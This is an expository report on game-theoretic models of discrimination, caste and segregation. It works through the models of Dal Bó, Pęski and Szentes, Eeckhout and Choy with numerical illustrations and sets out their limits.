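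The difference comes from what the serfs do for each other. The king with three serfs gives them nothing. Each serf tolerates the king to keep his profitable dealings with the other two, who would stop cooperating with him if he rebelled. An employer who turns away an outsider to keep her suppliers acts for a similar reason, but among the serfs, the victims do most of the enforcing.

Like Akerlof's villagers, the serfs could do better by changing the rule together. If all three defected against the king but kept cooperating with each other, each would average (0 + 2 + 2)/3, or 4/3, four times what he gets under the king. That arrangement would also be an equilibrium, and it requires a δ of only 0.6. But one serf cannot make this change alone, because under the existing norm the others treat his defiance of the king as an offence.

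### A society of three castes

Dal Bó also describes a society of ten people who are equally likely to meet, where the loss from cooperating with a defector is again −1. One person is in the high caste, three are in the middle and six are in the low. The high-caste member always defects. Middle-caste members cooperate with each other and with the high-caste member but defect against the low caste. Low-caste members cooperate with everyone. The table shows what a member of each caste earns in a meeting.

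| | Meets high | Meets middle | Meets low | Average per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High (1 person)** | – | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Middle (3 people)** | −1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| **Low (6 people)** | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2/3 |

A middle-caste member, for example, has nine possible partners. She gets −1 from the one above her, 2 from each of her two equals and 4 from each of the six below, for a total of 27, or an average of 3 per partner.

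The society earns 4 + 9 + 4 = 17 per period. If everyone cooperated, each person would get 2 and the total would be 20. Compared with that equal outcome, the top four people gain 5 in total and the bottom six lose 8. Caste is therefore wasteful, but four of the ten would be worse off without it. Only the high-caste member exploits everyone else, but those in the middle submit to just one person and exploit six, so they still come out well ahead.

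If everyone defects forever after a breach, as in the kingdom, sustaining caste also takes more patience than sustaining equality. People at the bottom have less to lose, so they are harder to deter. A low-caste member who cheats an equal gains 2 and then loses 2/3 in each later period, so δ must be at least 3/4. In the equal society, a δ of 1/2 is enough, as it was for two fixed partners.

The ten people have the same skills, tastes and wealth. Dal Bó notes that the division into castes is arbitrary in his examples but may in reality follow race, religion or gender.

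### Punishing everyone or only the offender

In the kingdom, one serf's defiance ruins all four people. Dal Bó's general proof uses a less drastic punishment, which lasts a fixed number of periods before the community returns to normal. But during those periods everyone defects against everyone, and the innocent suffer as much as the offender.

He therefore also considers what he calls personal punishment. Bystanders still help punish the offender, but two people who have done nothing wrong must go on treating each other as before, whatever others have done.

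This creates a difficulty in an unequal society. Suppose a serf defies the king, and for some time everyone defects against him and he defects back. During that time, an obedient serf gets 0 when he meets the rebel, 2 when he meets the other obedient serf and −3 when he meets the king, so his average falls from 1/3 to −1/3. If he rebelled too, he would get 0 during his own punishment, so he may prefer joining the rebel to punishing him. If he does join, the punishment fails, so the first serf had no reason to fear it.

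Dal Bó solves the problem as Kandori did, by having the offender cooperate while the others defect. An obedient serf then gets 4 from the rebel instead of 0, so while the rebel is being punished his average rises to (4 + 2 − 3)/3 = 1, three times what he gets in ordinary times.

One period of this punishment is enough to sustain the kingdom when δ is 9/10. The rebel saves 3 by defying the king. In the next period he gets −3 instead of his usual average of 1/3, and that loss of 10/3 is worth 3 today. If he refuses to submit, his punishment starts again, so by the same calculation he gains nothing by refusing.

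For games in general, Dal Bó adds the condition that some act of submission must leave the punisher ahead of the offender by at least the highest payoff in the game. The kingdom meets this condition because the gap is 4 − (−3) = 7 and the highest payoff is 4. A supplier who only stops dealing with a customer would not meet it, since both then get nothing from each other. Dal Bó gives an example of a game that doesn't need the condition, but a community that relies on shunning may still have to add a fine or some other payment by the offender, or accept that innocent people will suffer too.

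Both kinds of punishment also work in communities too large for people to follow everyone's conduct, as long as they can see labels. Dal Bó illustrates this with a surf camp that made the day's worst wave-stealer wear a pink jersey, which entitled everyone else to steal waves from him.

### Whether the threat is credible

Dal Bó compares his norms to the caste rules that Akerlof described, but writes that the punishments in Akerlof's equilibrium are not credible. If nobody breaks the code, nobody has to carry out a punishment, so an ordinary equilibrium can include punishments that people would not impose if someone did break it. Economists call an equilibrium perfect if each person would still want to follow the plan after any breach, and Dal Bó writes that Akerlof's equilibrium is not perfect.

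In the ten-household example, the code requires each household to shun outcastes however many there are. A household clearly does better by obeying when there is one outcaste, but it would rather join the outcastes when there are four, since being cast out is a weak penalty once the outcastes have a working economy of their own. So no single household wants to carry out the village's threat to shun four others, even though the code prescribes a penalty for failing to do so.

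Dal Bó answers the criticism by checking what a person would do in each situation that could arise: when nobody has offended, when she is being punished, and when someone else is. In each case she does best to follow the norm, because departing from it starts a new punishment that targets her, alone or with others. Like Kandori's label equilibrium, the norm also recovers from mistakes.

His answer covers only people who act alone. The three serfs would still gain by rebelling together, and so would the six members of the low caste. If they cooperated only among themselves, each would average 10/9 instead of 2/3. A stable caste society therefore depends on something outside the theorem that keeps its lower members from acting together, such as distrust or the lack of a safe way to agree on a plan.

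### When almost anything is an equilibrium

Dal Bó's theorem shows that the same game, with the same ten people, can sustain either the caste society or the equal one. He uses the equal one to explain corporate culture, where workers in changing teams hold each other to a high level of effort that their employer can't observe. Both societies fit the theory, as would one with two kings or one in which the castes changed places every year, so finding discrimination in a real community is no evidence that sanctions sustain it.

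The theorem is more useful for rebutting claims that something is impossible. Dal Bó shows, against Arrow's objection, that discrimination can last among people who would profit by ending it, even if they have the same tastes and skills and make only threats they would carry out. A norm that works in his proofs also continues to work if the payoffs change slightly. But the theorem establishes only that such a society could exist. To explain an actual one, an economist would need evidence that people expect sanctions and that their behaviour changes when the sanctions do.

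Some evidence counts against the simplest version of this explanation. *Those who can't sort, steal*, a study of rural India, associates stronger attachment to caste with more rent-seeking, that is, taking income from others by theft and similar means. The study argues that Akerlof's model cannot account for this, because everyone in the model obeys and so punishment and violence never occur. Dal Bó's model allows for punishment after a mistake, but it too predicts that people will normally obey.

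Sanctions may also explain caste only in part. *Caste in Stone* (Hoff and Pandey, 2026) applies the economics of identity, in which people follow their group's rules largely to preserve their sense of who they are. They might therefore follow those rules even where nobody would punish a breach.

We can narrow the range of outcomes by asking which ones people could reach without meeting to agree on them. A norm of unequal treatment works only if everyone knows who gets which treatment. Race, caste and gender are easy to see and hard to change, and people already notice them, so each can serve as what Thomas Schelling called a focal point, a solution that stands out enough for people to expect others to choose it. This helps explain why discrimination so often follows such traits. It doesn't explain which group ends up on top, or why a community would settle on unequal treatment when equal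 treatment requires no sorting.

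## Guilt by association: Pęski and Szentes's model of spontaneous discrimination

Kandori's labels record whether a person followed a rule, so a community has to settle on the rule first. In *Spontaneous Discrimination*, Pęski and Szentes (2012) study a cruder label that shows only roughly whom a person has dealt with, and that everyone is free to ignore. They show that people may still refuse profitable dealings with another group because accepting could lose them business with their own. The *American Economic Review* published the model in 2013.

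### A market with two colours

Everyone in the model has a physical colour, black or white, which never changes, and a social colour, also black or white, which can change. Neither affects productivity, and nobody likes or dislikes either one. Opportunities to do business arrive at random. When two people with an opportunity meet, one becomes the employer and the other the worker at random, so everyone plays both roles over a lifetime. Pęski and Szentes use the terms "employer" and "worker" because economists who study discrimination usually do, but they have in mind any dealing that benefits both sides.

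Each meeting has four steps:

1. Both people learn the profit *s* that the employer would make from the hire. It is random but always positive, and small profits are more common than large ones.
2. The employer sees the worker's two colours, but nothing else about his past, and decides whether to hire him.
3. If she hires him, she receives *s* and he receives a fixed wage. Otherwise both get nothing.
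4. With some probability, the employer's social colour resets. If she hired, she takes on either the worker's physical colour or his social colour. If she refused, her social colour becomes the same as her physical colour. The worker's social colour stays as it was.

Without social colours, everyone would hire everyone, because each hire brings a profit and nobody could hold it against the employer later. Physical colour alone makes no difference, even though employers can see it.

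The table lists the model's quantities, with made-up values as an illustration. Pęski and Szentes write δ for the frequency of opportunities, but this report uses *f* to avoid confusion with the discount factor.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| *M* | Wage | 10 |
| *f* | Opportunities per person per unit of time | 1 |
| *r* | Interest rate at which people discount the future | 0.05 |
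| γ | Chance that a meeting resets the employer's social colour | 1/2 |
| α | Chance that a reset after a hire copies the worker's physical colour and not his social colour | 1/2 |
| μ | The group's share of the population | 1/2 |
| λ | Sets the size of profits, which average 1/λ | 2 |

### What a hire costs the employer

Suppose a white employer meets a black worker whose social colour is also black. With probability 1 − γ her social colour stays the same whatever she does. Otherwise it turns black if she hires him and white if she refuses. Let *D* be how much better off a white person is, over her whole future, with a white social colour than with a black one. Hiring the worker rather than refusing him lowers her future payoff by γ*D* on average, so she hires him only if the profit is at least *x* = γ*D*.

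She is less wary of a white worker with a black social colour, because meeting him would turn her own social colour black only if the reset copied his social colour. Her cutoff for him is (1 − α)*x*. For a black worker with a white social colour it is α*x*, and for a worker who is white in both respects it is zero. Her current social colour doesn't affect these cutoffs, since it survives the meeting with the same probability whatever she decides. So *x* alone describes how all white employers behave, and a second number describes how all black employers behave.

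The next step is to find *D*. Social colour matters to a person only when she is the worker. Suppose for now that black employers hire everyone. A white worker with a black social colour then loses jobs only with white employers, who are a share μ of all employers. They refuse him when the profit is below (1 − α)*x*, which happens with probability

G((1 − α)*x*) = 1 − e^(−λ(1 − α)*x*).

Each time he is a worker, his black social colour costs him *M*μG((1 − α)*x*) on average. He is a worker *f*/2 times per unit of time. The loss continues until his social colour next resets, which happens at the rate γ*f*/2, and he discounts the future at the rate *r*. Dividing the loss per unit of time by *r* + γ*f*/2 therefore gives *D*. Multiplying *D* by γ gives the best cutoff for one white employer when all the others use *x*. In equilibrium it must equal *x* itself:

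*x* = *K*μG((1 − α)*x*), where *K* = *M*γ*f*/(2*r* + γ*f*).

*K* measures how much an employer has at stake. It rises with the wage, because she will want to earn that wage when she is next a worker. It also rises with her patience, the frequency of opportunities and the chance of a reset. Since *G* cannot exceed 1, no white employer gives up a profit larger than *K*μ to protect her social colour.

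Black employers may discriminate too. If they use a cutoff *y*, the best cutoff for a white employer becomes

*K* × max{0, μG((1 − α)*x*) + (1 − μ)[G(α*y*) − G(*y*)]}.

The new term is negative or zero. A black social colour now gives a white worker an advantage, because black employers refuse him less often than they refuse someone whose physical and social colours are both white. This makes white employers a little less afraid of acquiring a black social colour.

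### When the fear sustains itself

A cutoff of zero for both groups always satisfies these equations. If no white employer minds hiring a worker with a black social colour, no white person has a reason to avoid acquiring that colour. This is the colour-blind equilibrium, in which nobody's decision depends on physical or social colour.

Whether discrimination is also an equilibrium depends on how an employer responds when the others begin to discriminate slightly. Suppose black employers hire everyone and the other white employers raise their cutoff from zero to some very small amount. Her own best cutoff then rises by *K*(1 − α)μλ times that amount. If this multiple is greater than 1, she wants to discriminate more than they do. But her cutoff can't rise above *K*μ, so at some higher level her best cutoff is the same as theirs. Pęski and Szentes prove that an equilibrium with discrimination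 exists if, for at least one group,

λ > 1/(*K*(1 − α)μ),

and that otherwise the colour-blind equilibrium is the only one.

The condition requires the average profit from a hire, 1/λ, to be less than *K*(1 − α)μ. In the illustration, *K* is 5/0.6, or about 8.33, so λ must be above 0.48 and the average profit below about 2.08, roughly a fifth of the wage. Discrimination requires small profits because a slight fear is enough to stop a hire that is barely worth making. If most hires brought large profits, slightly fearful employers would still hire almost everyone, so they would have little to fear.

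Unlike in Kandori's folk theorem, patience alone does not guarantee that discrimination is possible. A person's social colour eventually resets, so even a perfectly patient person expects to carry a bad colour for only a limited time. As the interest rate approaches zero, *K* approaches the wage, which is 10 here, and discrimination would still require an average profit below 2.5.

Group size also matters, because a small minority is less able to return the discrimination it faces. If 90 percent of people are white and the other values stay the same, white employers can sustain discrimination once λ exceeds about 0.27, but black employers can do so only once it exceeds 2.4. At λ = 2, black employers would hire everyone in every equilibrium, while white employers might turn away nearly all black workers.

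### One group discriminates, or both

With equal groups and λ = 2, the average profit is 0.5. If only white employers discriminate, the cutoff *x* solves *x* = 4.17 × (1 − e^(−*x*)) and is about 4.10. White employers then treat the four kinds of worker as follows.

| Worker's physical and social colour | Chance that hiring him turns her social colour black | Smallest profit she accepts | Chance that she hires him |
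|---|---|---|---|
| White, white | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| White, black | 1/4 | 2.05 | 1.7% |
| Black, white | 1/4 | 2.05 | 1.7% |
| Black, black | 1/2 | 4.10 | 0.03% |

Hiring the fourth worker would bring a white employer a typical profit of 0.5, but she refuses because it would also give her an even chance of acquiring a black social colour, which would cost her about 8.2.

Black employers have no reason to retaliate in this equilibrium. A black person gains nothing from a black social colour among black employers, who hire everyone, and does slightly worse with white employers because of it, so no black employer would give up a profit to keep that colour. The roles can also be reversed, with black employers discriminating and white employers hiring everyone.

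In the segregated equilibrium, both groups discriminate. The cutoff on each side is about 4.02, a little lower than before because a white person with a black social colour now has a slightly better chance with black employers. With the illustration's other values, a segregated equilibrium with the same positive cutoff for both groups requires λ to be at least about 1.18, compared with 0.48 for one-sided discrimination.

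Pęski and Szentes show that when λ is large enough, each group's cutoff in any equilibrium is either close to zero or close to its maximum, and that all four combinations occur. A group they call weakly discriminating still hires almost everyone. As λ grows, a strongly discriminating group hires almost nobody with the wrong physical or social colour.

Nobody gains from discrimination in this model. Under colour-blind hiring, each person in the illustration earns 5.25 per unit of time, of which 5 is wages. When only white employers discriminate, black people earn about 2.8 and white people earn about 5.1, because white employers give up profits and get nothing in return. Under segregation, everyone earns about 2.6. In Dal Bó's caste society, by contrast, the upper castes gained from discrimination.

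Each white person still benefits individually from having a white social colour. Onuchic connects this with work by George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite, who call an attribute a social asset if it has value only because of a society's institutions. In their example, blue eyes have no use in themselves, but people may accept a poorer spouse who has them because their children will inherit blue eyes and marry better. Blue eyes are inherited, whereas people in Pęski and Szentes's market have to keep protecting their social colour by refusing work to others.

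### Contamination at second hand

White employers in the table almost never hire a white worker with a black social colour, even though that worker may never have hired a black person himself, only someone who had. This indirect contamination sustains the discrimination.

If α were 1, hiring would pass on only the worker's physical colour. A white employer would then always hire a white worker with a black social colour, because doing so would carry no risk. That worker would lose nothing by having a black social colour, so he would have had no reason to avoid hiring black workers. The formula gives the same result, since 1 − α is zero and no value of λ is large enough. If instead α were 0, so that hiring passed on only social colour, a white employer would not hesitate to hire a black worker whose social colour was white.

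Indirect contamination supplies second-order punishment, as Kandori's label rule did, even though refusing to hire always loses money. An employer in this market accepts the loss because hiring the worker would endanger her own prospects, whether or not she thinks he has done anything wrong. She doesn't need to find out whom he hired or why, because she can judge the risk from his present colours alone.

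Pęski and Szentes compare this with ideas of pollution in the Indian caste system. Some castes count as inherently polluted, and anyone who accepts food or a favour from a polluted person becomes polluted too. Only costly rituals remove the pollution. In the model, a white person with a black social colour recovers more easily. He only has to hire people who are white in both respects, or refuse the others, until his colour resets, which takes about four units of time on average in the illustration.

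The comparison shows that real communities have treated stigma as spreading through contact, but not that people obeyed the rules because they feared losing trade. Many may have believed that contact was polluting.

### The Klan that need not exist

An early draft of *Spontaneous Discrimination* (Pęski and Szentes, 2011) opened with a different example, a white community in the American South where some people belong to the Ku Klux Klan. Klan members punish non-whites and anyone who associates with them. The other white residents have no such bias, but they fear the Klan, so they may also refuse to hire a non-white applicant. Pęski and Szentes asked how large the Klan would have to be to sustain this discrimination, and answered that it need not have any members. Unbiased people may avoid those with the wrong associations simply because other unbiased people do.

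The historical Klan could punish people more harshly than by refusing to hire them. Choy (2024), in *A theory of discriminatory institutions*, notes that under Jim Crow, when social norms reserved many jobs for white people, employers and workers who broke those norms risked violence from mobs or the Klan. Because Pęski and Szentes's model leaves out violence, it shows how little may be needed to sustain a discriminatory norm but doesn't describe how the norm in the South worked.

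The 2011 draft also made a stronger claim than the later version. Its main theorem is about which equilibria are stable. Suppose each person occasionally reconsiders their cutoff and chooses the one that would be best if no one else changed theirs. An equilibrium is stable if this process restores it after a small disturbance to people's cutoffs. Pęski and Szentes prove that when λ is large enough, exactly three equilibria are stable (the two one-sided ones and the segregated one), so the colour-blind equilibrium is unstable.

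The illustration shows how a disturbance could grow. Suppose that 1 percent of white employers join a Klan and refuse everyone with a black physical or social colour, while black employers hire everybody. The other white employers now have a small reason for caution, and their best cutoff is 0.04. Once they all use 0.04, a black social colour becomes a greater disadvantage, and the best cutoff rises to 0.21. In the following rounds it rises to 0.82, 2.36, 3.78 and 4.07, and then settles at 4.10. If the Klan then disbanded, white employers would keep using this cutoff, because 4.10 is the equilibrium cutoff without the Klan.

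If profits were larger, the same Klan would have little effect. At λ = 0.4, below the threshold, the other white employers would settle on a cutoff of about 0.22 and turn away about 8 percent of workers who were black in both respects. If the Klan then disbanded, discrimination would fade away.

Even when λ is 2, colour-blindness survives some disturbances. If both groups start with exactly the same small cutoff, a white person with a black social colour loses jobs with white employers but gains nearly as many with black ones. The fear on each side then dies out, as long as the shared cutoff starts below about 0.33. But if two very small cutoffs differ even slightly, the larger grows and the smaller disappears.

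The theorem supports a stronger claim about discrimination than the folk theorems do, because under the stated conditions a community that begins without discrimination may not stay that way. But the result depends on people acting as if the present will last forever. A white employer who foresaw the growth from 0.04 to 4.10 might become cautious even sooner. If people could agree to ignore social colour, they would all be better off. The theorem also assumes that everyone can see social colours. If people couldn't, they would have nothing to fear, and the colour-blind equilibrium would be the only one.

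### An answer to the competition objection

Pęski and Szentes accept Arrow's premise that an employer who hires without regard to colour earns more on her hires. In the one-sided equilibrium, a white person who hired everyone would make an average profit of 0.5 each time she was the employer, nearly double the 0.26 that other white employers make. But she would have a black social colour about a third of the time, and white employers would then almost always refuse to hire her. Her total earnings would fall from about 5.1 per unit of time to about 4.4. Employers in this market discriminate because it maximises their income, so competition does not push them to stop.

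The sanction works because everyone who hires must sometimes ask others for work. A firm that only hired would not need a white social colour. It could freely employ the workers others turned away, since workers in the model never refuse a job from an employer with the wrong social colour. To deter such a firm, the sanction has to reach it through someone it depends on, such as suppliers, customers or staff.

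Dewan and Wolton (2022), in *A Political Economy of Social Discrimination*, fill part of this gap. They keep the idea of a social identity that passes from one person to another, but separate firms from workers and require both to consent to a job. The market can then segregate completely, with majority firms hiring only majority workers and majority workers accepting jobs only from majority firms. A majority firm that hired a minority worker could have trouble recruiting. Minority workers are unemployed more often and for longer, and minority-owned firms are less productive than majority-owned ones. This segregation is an equilibrium only if the ratio of majority workers to majority firms is neither too low nor too high.

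### Telling fear from dislike

Fear of sanctions and plain dislike can produce the same hiring figures. In the illustration, white employers make an average profit of 4.6 on the workers they hire who are black in both respects, compared with 0.5 on those who are white in both respects. An employer who disliked black workers would also hire them only when the profit was unusually high. In their 2011 draft, Pęski and Szentes therefore look at how white employers treat other white people. These employers accept a white worker with a black social colour only if the profit is at least 2.05, so those hires bring an average of 2.55. Pęski and Szentes predict that the more black people a white worker has dealt with, the more profit a white employer will make from hiring him.

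To test this, an economist would need records of workers' past dealings as well as their employers' profits. Even then, the result could have another explanation, since an employer who disliked black people might also dislike white people who associate with them.

A second prediction of the model is that people would never discriminate if they knew nobody could observe their dealings. Pęski and Szentes infer that discrimination should be more common in villages, where people know each other's business, than in large cities. A dislike of the other group or a belief about its average ability would not disappear just because nobody was watching.

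The model also distinguishes norms from statistical discrimination. In the segregated equilibrium, white employers avoid black workers and black employers avoid white ones. If colour indicated productivity, it would indicate the same thing to black and white employers.

Some of the older studies that Pęski and Szentes cite fit their account better than others. A 1952 study by R. D. Minard found that white coal miners in West Virginia would sit beside black colleagues on the miners' buses but refused to sit beside the same men on interstate buses. Different expectations in the two places could explain the change, but a fixed dislike would not. Pęski and Szentes also cite Henri Tajfel's experiments, in which teenage boys favoured their own group when dividing money, even though the groups were artificial. A preference that arises so easily is closer to Becker's taste for discrimination than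 to fear of one's own group.

### What if workers could accept less?

Pęski and Szentes fix the wage at *M* for everyone, so discrimination in their model appears as lost jobs, never as lower pay. They acknowledge that this assumption may matter a great deal. If black workers could offer to work for less, more white employers would hire them. More white people would then have black social colours, so having one would be less of a handicap and there would be less reason to discriminate.

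With the illustration's numbers, the risk of hiring a white worker with a black social colour costs a white employer 2.05, so the worker can persuade her to hire him by accepting a wage of 7.95 instead of 10. His social colour then costs him at most 2.05 when he meets a white employer, whereas it used to cost him the entire wage almost every time. White employers therefore have much less to fear from acquiring a black social colour, and their cutoff for workers who are black in both respects drops from 4.10 to at most 0.85. This lower cutoff reduces the pay cut a worker has to offer, which lowers the cutoff again, to at most 0.18, and so on towards zero.

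Pęski and Szentes suggest making the rule for social colour depend on pay. If hiring a black worker at a low wage made the employer's social colour more likely to turn white, a pay cut would no longer undermine the norm in the same way. They also report preliminary results in which their main findings hold as long as wages cannot fall to zero, and they note that employers may pay more than they have to, for example to motivate workers they cannot watch. In the calculation above, however, no wage has to fall below 5.90, so a low minimum wage would not preserve the norm, and something would have to stop workers from undercutting each other.

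Dewan and Wolton let wages adjust in an extension of their model. Discrimination persists, and minority workers can expect lower pay as well as fewer jobs. Flexible wages therefore don't eliminate discrimination in every theory of this kind, but in Pęski and Szentes's market, discrimination depends in large part on the fixed wage.

### How much depends on the updating rule

When an employer refuses a worker, her social colour can only move towards her physical colour, even if the worker belongs to her own group. Pęski and Szentes justify this rule by saying that others will see a white employer who gives up a profitable black worker as loyal to whites. They admit that they adopted it mainly to simplify the mathematics, because it lets one number describe each group's behaviour.

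Other rules can lead to the same outcome. Pęski and Szentes say that letting employers see a random sample of the physical colours of a worker's past partners, for example, would complicate the analysis without changing their main results. Discrimination also remains possible with more traits and more labels, provided that one label works like social colour and λ is large. But a label that carried no information about past hiring would leave only the colour-blind equilibrium. Pęski and Szentes do not work out in general which labels make discrimination possible, so readers can't assume the result covers every kind of gossip or reputation.

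The exact distribution of profits matters less, because discrimination can also arise under other distributions if enough deals bring a profit close to zero. If some deals could also lose money, there might be stranger equilibria in which white employers prefer black workers and black employers prefer white ones.

### Why skin colour and not height

The model's mathematics doesn't depend on race, so the two physical colours could just as well stand for tall and short. Pęski and Szentes offer two reasons why communities discriminate by skin colour and not by height. One is that people can see skin colour more easily than some other traits, such as eye colour. The other is that relatives usually have similar skin colour, while many tall people have short parents, siblings or children. A tall person can't avoid associating with short people, so a norm that punished such contact would punish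 nearly everyone.

The argument about families implies, though Pęski and Szentes don't say so, that contamination by contact is a poor explanation for discrimination against women, since nearly every family includes both men and women. A norm against hiring women would have to distinguish between contact at home and contact at work, but the model has only one kind of contact.

The Cagots of the French and Spanish Pyrenees are a historical counterexample to the argument about visibility. Dewan and Wolton recount that their neighbours shunned them for about a thousand years. Cagots had to use separate church doors and faced severe punishment for drinking from the same basin as others or walking barefoot in the street, because people thought contact with them was contaminating. Yet they did not differ from their neighbours in appearance, family name, language or religion. Contamination was central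 to the case, as it is in the model, but the authorities had to create a visible mark by making the Cagots wear badges.

In Dewan and Wolton's model, employers and workers can discriminate by a trait only after a symbolic policy, such as a ban on burqas or minarets, has drawn attention to it. Politicians may adopt such a policy because majority workers want it. These workers compete with the minority for jobs, unlike the white workers in Pęski and Szentes's market, whom every employer hires under colour-blind hiring. They gain if majority firms stop hiring minority workers, as long as they don't lose too many jobs at minority-owned firms. A majority of voters may then support a norm that makes the whole economy poorer.

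## Segregation as a support for cooperation: Eeckhout and Choy

Discrimination makes everyone poorer in Pęski and Szentes's market, but in Jan Eeckhout's and James Choy's models it can leave people better off on average. Partners in these models can cheat each other and walk away, but they lose more by walking away when communities refuse outsiders.

### Why new partnerships start badly

Eeckhout (2006), in *Minorities and Endogenous Segregation*, studies a marriage market in which people meet at random and differ only in colour, which has no effect on what they earn. Partners play the prisoner's dilemma in every period, and either can leave. New partners know nothing about each other's past.

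These assumptions rule out the punishments in the earlier models. A victim cannot retaliate against a cheat who has left, and strangers cannot punish someone whose record they don't know. Potoms and Truyts (2016) explain in *On Symbols and Cooperation* that contagion fails too, because the population is infinite and the defections that follow one person's cheating reach only a negligible part of it.

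A cheat can lose only her partner, and that loss hurts her only if a new partnership is worth less than an established one. With the same payoffs as before (2 each for cooperation, 4 for cheating a cooperator, 0 each for mutual defection) and a discount factor of 0.9, an established partnership is worth 20. If new partners cooperated from the start, someone who cheated would get 4 today and a new partnership worth 20 tomorrow, which is worth 18 today. She would cheat, because the total of 22 is more than the 20 she would get by continuing to cooperate.

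New partnerships therefore have to begin with a phase without cooperation, which economists call incubation. If it lasts one period, cheating is worth 20.2, still slightly too much to keep established partners honest. If it lasts two, a new partnership is worth 16.2 and cheating 18.6, so they stay honest. But two periods is longer than needed to deter cheating, and the excess lowers the value of every new partnership.

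### Colour as a signal to cooperate

When everyone ignores colour, every new pair goes through incubation, an initial period without cooperation. In Eeckhout's segregation equilibrium, as Potoms and Truyts describe it, new partners of the same colour skip this period and cooperate immediately, while partners of different colours still go through it.

Suppose there are three colours, equally common among the people looking for partners. A newcomer has a one-in-three chance of a partnership worth 20 and a two-in-three chance of one worth 16.2, so a new partnership is worth about 17.5 on average. Cheating is worth 19.7, just below the 20 from staying honest. Mixed pairs also have reason to stay together, because leaving to look for a partner of one's own colour is worth only 15.7. Everyone does better than under the colour-blind rule, since people waste less time on bad starts and the threat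 of having to start again is still enough to deter cheating.

Segregation can leave some people worse off when groups differ in size. Suppose two colours each make up 40 percent of the people looking for partners and the third makes up 20 percent, and that mixed pairs never cooperate and split up after one period. A new partnership is then worth about 17.4 to members of the large groups but only 14.3 to members of the small one, who take longer to find each other.

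Eeckhout's general results follow the same pattern. Colour-blind equilibria can almost always be improved on, even under the same limits on information and enforcement. Segregation makes everyone better off for some distributions of colour, but for others the majority gains and the minority may lose. He also finds that favouring the minority can raise total welfare.

One could reply that the improvement does not depend on colour itself. In his model, colour is only a public signal that two strangers use to decide whether to trust each other at once. They could instead roll a die and cooperate immediately if it showed a one or a two. With the numbers above, a new partnership would again be worth 17.5, and everyone would have the same chance of a good start.

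Colour's advantage over a die must be practical. Both partners can see colour without arranging anything, and neither can dispute it or ask for another try, as they could with a roll. A die works only if strangers have agreed to use it and know what each number means. These advantages may explain why a community would coordinate on colour, but they don't show that it needs to.

### Partners who could agree to do better

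Choy objects to Eeckhout's account of what two people of different colours would do once they had met. In the example with three equal groups, each expects 16.2 from the partnership. If they skipped the bad start, each would get 20, and both would still have reason to stay honest afterwards. They would only have to talk to each other to arrange this, and Choy finds it implausible that people would keep passing up such gains.

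Choy therefore requires an equilibrium to satisfy a condition called bilateral rationality, which Parikshit Ghosh and Debraj Ray introduced in 1996. The condition rules out any equilibrium in which two partners could switch to a different plan that would benefit at least one of them, harm neither, and give both a reason to keep to it. Eeckhout's segregation fails this test. Colour-blind incubation is open to the same objection, because any two new partners would like to skip the bad start. Ghosh and Ray solved this problem by assuming that some people always cheat, which makes an honest partner worth keeping.

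A theory of segregation has to explain why a partnership with an outsider is worth less than one with an insider, even when both partners are free to make it work as well as they can. *Social Division with Endogenous Hierarchy* (Choy, 2018) attributes the difference to reputation, because people who have dealt with another group seem less trustworthy to their own.

### Choy's model step by step

Each person in Choy's model has a fixed number of slots for relationships. Young people start with all but one slot filled by members of their own group, such as relatives and childhood friends. To fill the empty slot, a person pays a search cost and meets a random person who is also searching. Each sees the other's group and which groups the other has ever dealt with, but not how the other behaved. If either refuses the relationship, both have to search again.

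Partners then choose how closely to cooperate. Closer cooperation is worth more to both, but it also gives each of them more to gain by cheating. A relationship ends when someone cheats, and the cheat has to pay for a new search. Partners can therefore cooperate up to the point where the extra gain from cheating equals the expected cost of finding a replacement, discounted by one period. With *G* equally large groups, a search cost of *c*, and a person who would form partnerships with γ of the groups, the limit is

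gain from cheating = δ × *c* × *G*/γ.

She expects to need *G*/γ searches. The fewer groups she is willing to deal with, the longer she has to search and the more her partners can trust her.

Suppose there are two groups, δ is 0.9 and each search costs 20. The payoffs of 8 and 7 below are made up, but the first is larger because a higher limit allows closer cooperation.

| | Deals only with her own group | Would deal with both groups |
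|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of replacing a partner | 40 | 20 |
| Largest gain from cheating that this cost deters | 36 | 18 |
| Value per period of a filled slot | 8 | 7 |
| Value per period of an empty slot | 4 | 5 |

An empty slot is worth less than a filled one because filling it requires a search. At a discount factor of 0.9, a cost of 40 today equals 4 in every period, so the slot is worth 8 − 4 = 4 per period. For someone who would deal with both groups, it is worth 7 − 2 = 5.

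Suppose a member of the higher group has ten slots, nine of them filled, and meets a member of the lower group. If she refuses him, her nine relationships bring 72 per period and the empty slot is worth 4, for a total of 76. If she accepts, all her partners will see this and expect her to deal with the lower group again. They will conclude that she could replace any of them at half the cost, and will trust her with less. Each of her ten relationships is then worth 7, for a total of 70, so she refuses.

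Her partners' belief would be correct, because once she has dealt with the lower group, doing so again does no further harm to her reputation and saves her another search. In Choy's model, "less trustworthy" means only that she has more to gain by cheating, while her honesty and skills stay the same.

The number of relationships matters because a loss of reputation affects all of them. With three slots, she would get 21 by accepting and 20 by refusing, so she would accept. Choy proves that if searching is costly enough, segregation is an equilibrium whenever people have enough relationships.

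This also explains why people would carry out a punishment when they are not the victims. Her partners reduce their dealings with her to protect themselves from being cheated, not because they want to enforce a rule against outsiders. They would do so even if nobody could punish them for being lenient.

### Why one group has to accept the other

The man from the lower group also has nine relationships worth 8 each. If he accepts the offer, the tenth is worth 7, and if he refuses, his empty slot is worth 4. His other partners don't trust him any less for accepting, because they know that members of the higher group normally refuse people like him. He would have to search just as long as before for a replacement, so he accepts.

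Suppose instead that both groups refused each other. A member of the higher group who had once dealt with an outsider would then find it no easier than before to find partners in the other group, so her own partners would have no reason to trust her less. She would lose nothing by accepting an outsider and would accept the next one she met. Mutual refusal therefore breaks down, because members of one group have reason to fear losing their partners' trust only if the other group is willing to deal with them.

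Choy proves that with two groups, if the conditions for segregation are met by some margin, this one-sided pattern is the only way to keep the groups apart. Either group could be the higher one. With three groups, the refusals may also form a cycle, in which the first group refuses the second, the second refuses the third, and the third refuses the first.

The asymmetry resembles the food rules that the anthropologist Adrian Mayer recorded in a village in central India, where higher castes refused food from lower ones but not the reverse. In the example, though, members of both groups end up dealing only with their own group and earn the same income, whereas in Dal Bó's caste society a high-caste member received six times as much as a low-caste member.

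Choy's solution is also limited, because it lets two partners renegotiate freely but not the community as a whole. Someone who has lost her reputation would like everyone to agree to disregard the loss, but she cannot arrange that by talking to one partner at a time.

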